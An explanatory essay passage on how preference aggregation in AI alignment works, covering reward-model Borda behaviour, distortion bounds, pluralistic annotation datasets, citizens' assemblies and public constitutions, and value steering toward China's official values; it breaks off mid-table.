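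The formula describes one person whose choices are a little noisy, but developers apply it to everyone's choices as if that one person had made them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary annotator a "mythical user".

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B by 2 units, 40 per cent prefer B to A by 10 units, and each chooses according to the formula.

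| | Share of annotators | Utility of A minus utility of B | How often they pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | 2 | 88.1% |
| Second group | 40% | −10 | 0.005% |
| Everyone, on average | | −2.8 | 52.8% |

On average, people would be better off with B by 2.8 units. But annotators pick A about 53 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores A about 0.11 higher. Training can turn this small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of training, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(k × reward), where k measures how hard the developers push towards high rewards. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B at first, a k of 20 makes it give A 91 per cent of the time.

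The average of −2.8 depends on comparing utilities between people. The units in the table measure how consistently people choose, so averaging them assumes that noise in choices can serve as a common unit, the same assumption made when comparing a model's answers in English and Arabic. But members of the second group may almost never pick A because they care a great deal, or because they read both responses carefully.

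Pooling doesn't add up even these utilities, because a person's influence reaches its limit once they pick the same option every time. If the second group preferred B by 1,000 units, A would still get about 53 per cent of the choices. Below that limit, people who choose more consistently have more influence. Suppose everybody cares equally, but the 60 per cent who prefer A answer hastily and pick it only 70 per cent of the time, while the others always pick B. A then gets 42 per cent of the choices, so B wins although most people prefer A. The procedure therefore includes a normalisation rule, though few developers would call it that.

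### The Borda count

With more than two responses, the winner also depends on what else is on the list. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of choices that a response wins against the others:

Borda(a) = Σ P(a ≻ b) / (N − 1)

The sum runs over every other response b, and N is the number of responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted average for each response equals the actual average, and a higher average requires a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

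Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and everyone always picks the response they rank higher.

| | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | **70%** | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority of annotators prefer A to each of the other two options, but B gets the highest reward because everybody prefers it to C. The fitted model predicts that annotators will pick B over A 58 per cent of the time, when only 40 per cent of them do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to choose an option that beats every other among the faults that reward models inherit from Borda's rule.

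Whether this is a fault depends on what we want from a compromise. B is everybody's first or second choice, while 40 per cent of people rank A last. Borda's rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and others hate, which critics say rewards blandness.

The influence of C is harder to defend. Suppose C is a clumsier rewording of B. If C weren't on the list, A would win by 60 to 40. Chatbots often produce several versions of the same answer, so the winner may depend on how many versions happened to get into the data. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but developers have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

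Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60 per cent who prefer A pretend to rank C above B, B's Borda count falls to 40 per cent and C's rises to 50, so A wins with 60 per cent.

Even routine data cleaning can change the result. When annotators split on a pair, many developers replace their votes with the majority's choice before fitting the model, treating the minority's votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the example, A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none, so A now wins.

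Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to minorities with the example of a chatbot that advises American students on university applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government award for poorer students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for most users but seriously harms those who need it. Mentioning the grant has a higher average utility than leaving it out, but a lower Borda count.

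The two measures rank responses the same way if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response. This is plausible when disagreement is mostly noise, but not when a few people have a lot at stake in one response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utilities from pooled choices alone. They don't treat average utility as always the better target, because it could give too much power to people with the most extreme preferences.

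Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. One version is a Thurstonian model like Mazeika and colleagues', but here each response's variance includes disagreement between annotators. They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model preferred the harmful response. Another version of their method, which scored each response near the bottom of its range, did so for 13 per cent, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This cautious scoring favours responses that no large group rates badly, but it could also suppress anything controversial.

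### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage as distortion. They divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility that a training method achieves, and take the worst case across populations. A policy is a rule for how often to give each response. A distortion of 3 means that in some population, average utility could have been three times as high, even though the developers had unlimited data.

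They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses by the same formula:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp( −β (u(x) − u(y)) ))

The number β sets how consistently people choose. No method that asks each person for only one comparison can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

To see why, take β = 5. Suppose about 2.5 per cent of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while everyone else gives the special response 0 and all the others 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's faint one cancel out, so annotators as a whole split evenly on every pair. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, against 0.010 for each of the others, which makes it about 2.5 times as good. But the choices don't show which response it is.

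An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, instead of fitting a reward model. In the example with A, B and C, that policy always gives A. When majority preferences form a cycle, as with the clinic, the school and the road, it gives each response a third of the time.

The next table shows the guarantees when developers don't limit how far training may change the chatbot. The bound for standard training is D².

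| β | How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning: distortion | Standard training: distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true figure for standard training may be well below what the last column shows. Gölz and colleagues prove only that it is higher than the figure for Nash learning, and that it is at least about β when β is large.

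Nash learning doesn't always do better than standard training. We can express the first example in these terms by setting β to 10 and dividing the utilities by 10, so that A gives the first group 0.2 and B gives the second group 1. The average utility is then 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B. Both methods choose A, because annotators pick it more than half the time, and so both fall short of B's average utility by a factor of 3.3.

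Ratios can also make small losses look large. In the population used to prove the lower bound, picking the wrong response lowers average utility by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gölz and colleagues show that large proportional losses are possible, but not that they are common or that people would notice them.

Using the same β for everyone again makes a hidden comparison between people's utilities, because doubling one person's utilities and halving their β would leave their choices unchanged. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 caps how much any one person can count, but it doesn't determine whose utilities span the whole range.

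In practice, developers limit how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues found that standard training can then do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. In their example, most comparisons involve a response c that the original chatbot almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two responses, a and b, in the wrong order. Since the limit keeps the chatbot from giving c often, it has to choose between a and b, and it picks the worse one.

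This now looks like a problem more with the data than with the method. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the earlier study, analyse a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. They show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the chatbot originally gives. Without this mismatch, the distortion of RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible. The case for abandoning reward models is therefore weaker than the 2025 results suggested, and developers have more reason to check which responses their annotators see.

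### Unanimity and majorities

We can also judge a method by whether it respects people's rankings, which doesn't require comparing how much they care. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward models against two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that when everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, provided the reward model can represent that ranking. In the Borda example, the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, but the fitted rewards put B first.

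The Borda count satisfies unanimity. But a real reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it can't set each response's score independently. Ge and colleagues study models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that fitting these models with the Bradley–Terry formula, or with many similar methods, can violate both conditions.

To see how unanimity can fail, suppose the only features are detail and warmth. Sixty per cent of annotators like detail slightly more than they dislike warmth, and the rest like warmth slightly more than they dislike detail. Everyone would welcome a response with a little more of both, in equal amounts. The data contain one pair of responses that differ only by a full unit of detail and another that differ only by half a unit of warmth. The majority wins each comparison by 60 to 40, which gives detail a weight of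 about 0.41 and warmth a weight of about −0.81. The warmth weight is twice as large in magnitude only because the second pair differed by half as much. The reward model therefore penalizes the equal increase in detail and warmth that everyone wanted. A unanimous vote between two nearly identical responses has too little effect on the weights to correct this.

Halpern and colleagues report that later work showed unanimity can also fail with more complex reward models. Neither result establishes how often unanimity fails in practice.

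Ge and colleagues also tried fitting rewards to the majority's choice on each pair. This satisfies majority consistency, but they proved that no weighted-sum method using only majority choices can always respect unanimity. They then designed a version of Copeland's rule that satisfies both conditions. Arrow's theorem allows this because neither condition is his independence condition. Their rule would still give nothing to the minority in the first example, however much B mattered to them.

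### Keeping groups separate

If pooling hides disagreement, developers could fit a separate reward model to each group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) places the proposals for this on a range from MaxMin-RLHF to personalisation. MaxMin-RLHF is meant to maximise the reward of the group that scores lowest, much as Rawls favoured the worst-off member of society.

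This requires comparing reward levels between groups, and the Bradley–Terry formula can't determine those levels because it depends only on differences between rewards. In the first example, we could set the first group's rewards to 2 for A and 0 for B, and the second group's to 0 for A and 10 for B. If the chatbot must give one response, A and B tie, because each leaves one group with 0. Adding 5 to both of the first group's rewards makes B the better choice, while adding 5 to both of the second group's makes A better. Neither change affects anybody's choices, so the developers have to decide what reward counts as equally bad for both groups.

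Personalisation avoids some of these comparisons by giving different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that uses each user's group memberships. They compare each group's average utility with the best any single policy could give that group, and guarantee every group the same bound D, even when groups overlap. Nobody has to decide whether one group's gain outweighs another's loss. Within each group, the method still assumes a shared β and utilities between 0 and 1.

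The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. The method also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and its guarantee is weaker for small groups because they supply less data.

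Developers could instead ask each annotator for more than one comparison. If two responses each get half the choices, either everybody is indifferent or the population is split into two strongly opposed halves. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases. If each person answers the same question twice, however, indifferent people will often change their answer, while people with strong preferences rarely will. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences, and that the time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. Using either signal still requires assuming that it means the same thing for careful and hasty annotators.

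### Who the annotators are

Even a perfect rule for combining choices can only represent the people whose choices developers collect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors optimises an implicit rule for combining those choices, not society's preferences. Some open datasets come from very few people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compare two such datasets with their own, Community Alignment, which they built mostly at Meta.

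| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Identifies which annotator made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |

The Anthropic data contain nearly 1,500 comparisons per annotator, so one person's tastes can have a considerable effect. The last row matters for keeping groups separate because outsiders can't divide choices by group without knowing which choices came from the same person.

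Community Alignment's annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and work in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. A labelling company recruited them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or region. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same responses.

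Recruiting more varied annotators doesn't help if the responses they see are all alike. Before collecting the dataset, the team had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples in the five countries, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel advice or writing help, and chose among four responses to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. The values came mainly from the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Preferences varied widely within every country.

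The team then gave the same requests to 21 models. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' 80 to 91 per cent of the time. In English, almost all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a region of the map that contained only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. The answers leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

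Developers usually generate the answers that annotators compare by sampling a model several times independently. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that, on average, only 15 per cent of sets of four such answers included one with traditional values, and only 30 per cent included one with survival values. An annotator who wants a religious answer to "I'm struggling with a loss" will often have to choose among four secular ones, and her choice will train the reward model to favour the secular answer she disliked least.

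When the team asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values. They also tested whether generating responses this way makes values easier to learn. They took prompts from PRISM, used GPT-4o in place of annotators, and trained two Llama models to favour each kind of value in turn. Fine-tuning on ordinary samples had almost no effect, even when the samples came from 21 different models, but models trained on the diverse samples expressed the target value better than the originals did in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, these figures may overstate how much people would notice the change.

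Community Alignment uses this method for its options, deliberately showing annotators responses that the chatbot rarely gives. This may lower average utility, since Oko and colleagues found that a mismatch between the responses annotators see and those the chatbot usually gives can do so. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The loss seems worth accepting in most cases, because a reward model fitted only to secular answers can't learn that some people wanted a religious one.

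## Citizens' assemblies and public panels as the source of values

Members of a citizens' assembly consider values directly, whereas annotators judge a few responses at a time and developers infer from their choices what a chatbot should value. The members are ordinary people, usually selected by lottery to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, for example, turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals.

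Mazeika and colleagues suggest a citizens' assembly as a source for a model's utilities. After finding what they considered disturbing preferences in GPT-4o and other models, they retrained a small model to choose as an assembly would. Another language model simulated all the citizens.

### Six simulated citizens for each question

The team took each citizen's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state from profiles in the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. They then made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability.

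Next they took 373 outcomes and drew 12,746 of the 69,378 possible pairs. For each pair, a group of six citizens voted on which outcome they preferred. Llama 3.3 70B played every citizen. The prompt gave it the profile and told it to answer with that person's biases and beliefs, and even to speak in a fitting accent. The target for each pair was the share of votes for the first outcome, x:

p = (votes for x) / 6

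Finally, they trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,196 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Training made this loss as small as possible:

loss = −p log P(x) − (1 − p) log P(y)

P(x) and P(y) are the model's probabilities of choosing each outcome. The loss is smallest when P(x) equals p, so if four of the six citizens vote for x, the model learns to choose x two-thirds of the time. A second term penalises changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary text, to protect its other abilities.

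| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the citizens' majority on test pairs | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| Open questions answered with the highest-utility option | 36.6% | 30.0% |

Training removed about two-thirds of the model's disagreements with the majority. The test pairs were new, but they came from the same 373 outcomes as the training pairs. Each outcome appeared in an average of about 55 training pairs, so the model had many chances to learn where the citizens placed it. The second row shows a fall of nearly a fifth, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as mostly preserving the model's use of its utilities. The new preferences may therefore guide open answers less well than the old ones did.

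They also report that political bias was "visibly reduced", judging by the model's new position on their map of political values, but they give no figure for the change.

### One model in every role

The experiment shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences with fairly little training. It is much weaker evidence that the new preferences are those of the American public, because a small Llama model learned them from a larger one. One control would be to train the small model on the large one's answers without any citizen profiles. If agreement with the citizens rose nearly as much, that would suggest the census data contributes very little.

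The 90.6 per cent figure is itself some reason for suspicion. Suppose the simulated citizens would split 60 to 40 on a question if thousands of them voted. A group of six would give the larger side a majority only 54 per cent of the time, tie 28 per cent of the time, and give the smaller side a majority 18 per cent of the time. Nobody could reliably predict majorities like these, so most of the questions must have produced lopsided votes. Many of the questions were probably easy, but Llama's simulated Democrats and Republicans may also have been too similar, as often happens when models imitate people from different countries.

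The result on political bias depends heavily on how the team set up the parties. Their prompt told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. This may have been an attempt to correct the way Llama simulated each party, but a different instruction would have moved the assembly's political centre. The team also assigned parties by coin toss, which made a farmer in Wyoming and a social worker in San Francisco equally likely to be Republican and left out independents. Llama 3.3 70B also simulated the politicians used as reference points on the map, so the same model produced both the assembly and the reference points it was compared with.

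Mazeika and colleagues justify their choice of target by saying that real assemblies produce balanced and ethically informed consensus. Real assemblies are supposed to reach that consensus through discussion, but the simulated citizens never talked to each other, so the team simulated an opinion poll.

Like annotators' pooled choices, the vote shares mix up agreement with strength of feeling. If all six citizens would slightly rather receive a kayak than a horse, the target is 100 per cent, the same as if they all preferred a cure for cancer to an asteroid impact. The retrained model would therefore tend to have strong preferences on trivial questions where citizens agree, and weak ones on important questions where they disagree.

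Real Americans could replace the simulated ones without any change to the training method. They would still be poor judges of GPT-4o's most notorious preferences, its exchange rates between lives in different countries, because an American assembly would give Nigerians and Japanese people no vote on what their own lives are worth. Mazeika and colleagues don't report those exchange rates for the retrained model.

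### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI, asked members of the public what principles a chatbot should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the result, which they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but few later exercises have published as much detail about their methods.

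Anthropic trains its models partly on a list of written principles, which it calls a constitution. A grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, which replaces some of the choices human annotators would otherwise make. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) saw this as a way to involve the public, because people can write and debate principles without knowing anything about training.

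A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They also had to have read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. In pilot studies without this screening, people had submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the screening wouldn't bias the sample too much, since 58 per cent of Americans knew of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who had heard of ChatGPT would have failed at least one of the two requirements, so the panel represents Americans who follow AI. The instructions were in English, which would have kept out adults who don't read it.

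Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. CIP removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or impossible to implement, which left 275. The participants did not discuss the statements with one another.

To choose among the statements, the team first sorted participants by their voting patterns, which produced two opinion groups of roughly 700 and 390 people. They then ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the chances that a random member of each group agrees with it:

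GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The researchers kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. The statements in the next table are invented.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | GAC | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 80% | 86.5% | 0.72 | No |
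| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86.0% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Statement 3 | 100% | 50% | 82.4% | 0.50 | No |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but it was more demanding than that, since statement 3 failed with the support of 82 per cent of participants. Either group could block a statement if fewer than 72.3 per cent of its members agreed. The rule is much like the Nash product, but it multiplies shares of support instead of gains in utility. It also gives the two groups equal weight, although one is nearly twice as large.

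The protection covers only minorities that the software identifies as a group. Suppose one person in ten in each of two groups rejects a statement on religious grounds, and everyone else agrees with it. The statement scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and passes easily.

Blocking a statement also leaves the dispute unresolved. Participants disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and over whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The team left both statements out of the constitution. A chatbot still has to respond when a user asks whether to give up a career to care for a parent, and if the public's principles don't cover the question, the rest of its training will shape the answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict.

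### The effect on the model

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
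| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo points rate models by how often people prefer one to another. A lead of 22 means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, so people would hardly have noticed the difference in harmlessness. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), calls this the only clear difference in its evaluations and describes it as small. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's principles may have had little bearing on those prompts.

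On a test that Santurkar and colleagues had made from opinion polls, the public's model gave answers that were less like Americans' than the other model's, by two to three points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's principles about impartiality. If they are right, Americans asked for a chatbot that does not share political opinions, and the model scored lower because it complied. A high score on such a test may therefore be the wrong goal even for developers who want to do what the public wants.

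### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compares the preferences of about 1,000 people with the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan, with about a third in the United States. They could explain their choices in their native language but had to be able to read English.

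OpenAI asked participants to rank responses to prompts on sensitive subjects, but didn't ask them to read its Model Spec. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts, with four responses to each. Three responses reflected different opinions about how best to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. A newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

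This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. If two people typically agreed 80 per cent of the time, no set of rules could do much better. The score may also reflect the model more than the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Having the model rank the responses again without the Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to the rules.

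Participants disagreed with the Spec most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked them against the participants' written reasons. Some proposals clarified wording, while others changed a principle.

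Internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. A change was less likely to be adopted if it affected one of the Spec's higher-ranking rules. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings. Someone may see no harm in one reply that tailors a political message to one voter, but OpenAI also has to consider what would happen if a campaign requested millions of them. OpenAI admits that its study asked about individual replies and gave people little reason to think about such effects. A longer exercise could have asked participants to consider them, and some might have changed their minds.

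Like Anthropic and CIP, OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. It says disagreements reveal cultural divides, so no single default can satisfy everyone, and suggests it may later define several defaults. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released data that pair contested prompts with explicit criteria for a good answer, drawn from participants' values. Scores based on these criteria predicted how people would rank responses that hadn't been used to develop the criteria. Researchers can therefore see why a crowd preferred an answer, which is useful when two groups choose the same answer for different reasons and might disagree on the next question.

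### Panels that deliberate

Neither company's participants discussed their views with each other. Other organisers have had participants deliberate, though mostly to advise on policy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab uses Deliberative Polling, which records people's opinions before and after they deliberate. In its report on a forum for Meta, the lab (2024) points out that unchanged opinions are also informative, because participants have kept them after hearing the counterarguments. The method doesn't have to resolve disagreement, since its result is the final distribution of opinion.

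In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in Colorado's law on AI. The proposals concerned algorithms that make decisions about people, not chatbots. According to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab compared the results with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberating from other influences on people's opinions at the time.

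A month later, a citizens' assembly met for four full days in French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* combines the assembly's proposals, addressed to political authorities, with a survey of 734 residents of the region. The organisers sought a panel as representative as four days of in-person meetings allowed, but people with small children or hourly wages can spare time for an online survey more easily than for such meetings. The choice of region also left out German- and Italian-speaking Swiss, who might have reached different conclusions.

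The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a one-day event with 99 participants in spring 2026. The organisers call it a stakeholder assembly, which suggests that they sought people with an interest in the subject rather than choosing participants by lottery. The assembly's recommendations on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight went to the Scottish and UK governments, which can accept or ignore them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced a 2026 forum with several AI companies about AI agents. This forum seems more directly relevant to what values a model should have, because its conclusions are meant for the companies that build the products.

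### Whom a panel can speak for

Public panels can improve on the default even if they are imperfect samples, because the company employees who would otherwise write the rules are even less typical of the population. A panel can also notice things the employees missed. For example, Anthropic's own constitution discouraged discrimination but didn't focus specifically on accessibility for disabled people, which the public raised without being prompted by the starting statements. In a policy memo, Anthropic cites this kind of blind spot as a reason to seek public input, along with the possibility of tailoring models to particular communities.

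Huang and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about morality may still accept principles that come from a fair procedure. On this view, a panel must avoid giving anyone an arbitrary advantage, but it doesn't have to discover the correct utilities.

That condition is hard to meet for a product with users all over the world. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population. The other 18 countries had about 37 participants each on average, and even a random sample of that size could easily misestimate national opinion by 16 percentage points. OpenAI could recruit more people, but it would still have to decide how many seats each country gets. Seats in proportion to population would give India and China together more than a third of the votes, while equal seats would give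 Iceland as many as India. These are the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open, and voting doesn't remove the need to choose them.

Requiring participants to pass an English test makes the problem worse, because in a country where few people read English well, those who do are likely to be more educated and more exposed to foreign media than their neighbours. Participants also judge responses in English, though a model may answer quite differently in Hindi or Japanese. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems in their multilingual survey, so the English requirement seems to be there for cost and convenience. Running a separate panel in each language would be better, if participants judged the model's responses in that language.

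### Who keeps the final say

Even a perfectly representative panel has only as much authority as the company gives it. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's intentions for its models. Its title page credits the company's staff, several of its models and many other contributors. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that a team in San Francisco determined the values of a system that operates in dozens of countries. It adds that such a thorough document appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate.

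A panel could make this worse by making decisions seem democratic when the company would have made them anyway. The company selects the participants, writes many of the questions, interprets the answers and can discard any result it dislikes. Huang and colleagues say they take seriously the responsibility of invoking the public's will, and OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of its survey.

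Still, a panel's advice can influence a company without being binding. Because OpenAI published its data, outsiders can look for places where the Spec still differs from what participants wanted. A panel would be harder to ignore if the company promised in advance to adopt each recommendation or publicly explain why not, and if an independent body chose the participants and the questions.

Letting a panel decide everything would also be a mistake. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) writes that assemblies are well suited to stating a society's values and the risks it will accept, but not to diagnosing technical failures or responding to emergencies. Assemblies could set limits on emergency action in advance and later review whether institutions had stayed within them.

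This is a sensible division of labour, but many disputes about chatbots combine both kinds of question. Whether a model should write personalised political messages depends on how much people value free expression and on how effective such messages are at scale. Experts could give the panel their best estimate of the effect and let it decide whether the risk is acceptable. After the company acted, a second panel could examine the company's reasons for rejecting any of the first panel's advice. That review would not carry much weight unless someone other than the company appointed the second panel and made sure it saw the relevant evidence.

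## Steering models toward Chinese social values

A government's requirements about an AI system's values are legally binding on the company, unlike a public panel's recommendations. China requires chatbots offered to the public on the mainland to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models support these values, and whether changing a model's internal activations can increase that support.

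### Dilemmas for twelve values

The twelve values are China's official ones, though Xu and colleagues call the list "Chinese Social Values" and describe it as rooted in traditional virtues.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| National | Prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony |
| Society | Freedom, equality, justice, rule of law |
| Personal | Patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendliness |

The study gives some of these words particular meanings. For example, it defines democracy as public participation in governance and collective decision-making, and doesn't mention elections. *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese value rules for training models, uses the same three levels.

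Xu and colleagues built the C-Voices dataset to test what a model would do when upholding a value means giving something up, whereas the Korean benchmark KorNAT asks models whether they agree or disagree with statements. The team took 200 topics from the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and matched each value with motives that conflict with it. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 then wrote dilemmas in Chinese, each with one action that upholds the value and one that follows the conflicting motive. Two graduate students reviewed all 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved. The team translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, and a reviewer for each language checked the result. The whole dataset cost about $5,800.

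The conflicting motives make many of the dilemmas rather easy. They set justice against trading money for power, equality against racial superiority, and patriotism against "blindly worshipping foreign things". Few people in any country would defend racial superiority, so choosing equality over it is weak evidence that someone holds Chinese values. A choice between two of the twelve values would be more revealing, since people who accept all twelve may still disagree about whether harmony matters more than freedom.

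One of the published examples contains such a conflict by accident. The governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow resorts that would bring growth but may damage wildlife habitats. The study counts backing the resorts as upholding freedom, on the grounds that local governments should be free to choose their own path. The French model Mistral-7B was asked to rate how closely this resembled its own choice, on a scale from 0 to 4. It answered 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its reason in Chinese was that wildlife matters more than growth. The study scores the Chinese answer as no support for freedom, but it defines harmony to include peaceful relations with nature, so the model may have been upholding harmony, another value on the list.

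### Support before and after steering

Xu and colleagues tested four openly available models, all much smaller than today's leading ones. The table shows the models' average ratings of actions that uphold the values, apparently converted to a scale from 0 to 100, with the gain from steering in brackets.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
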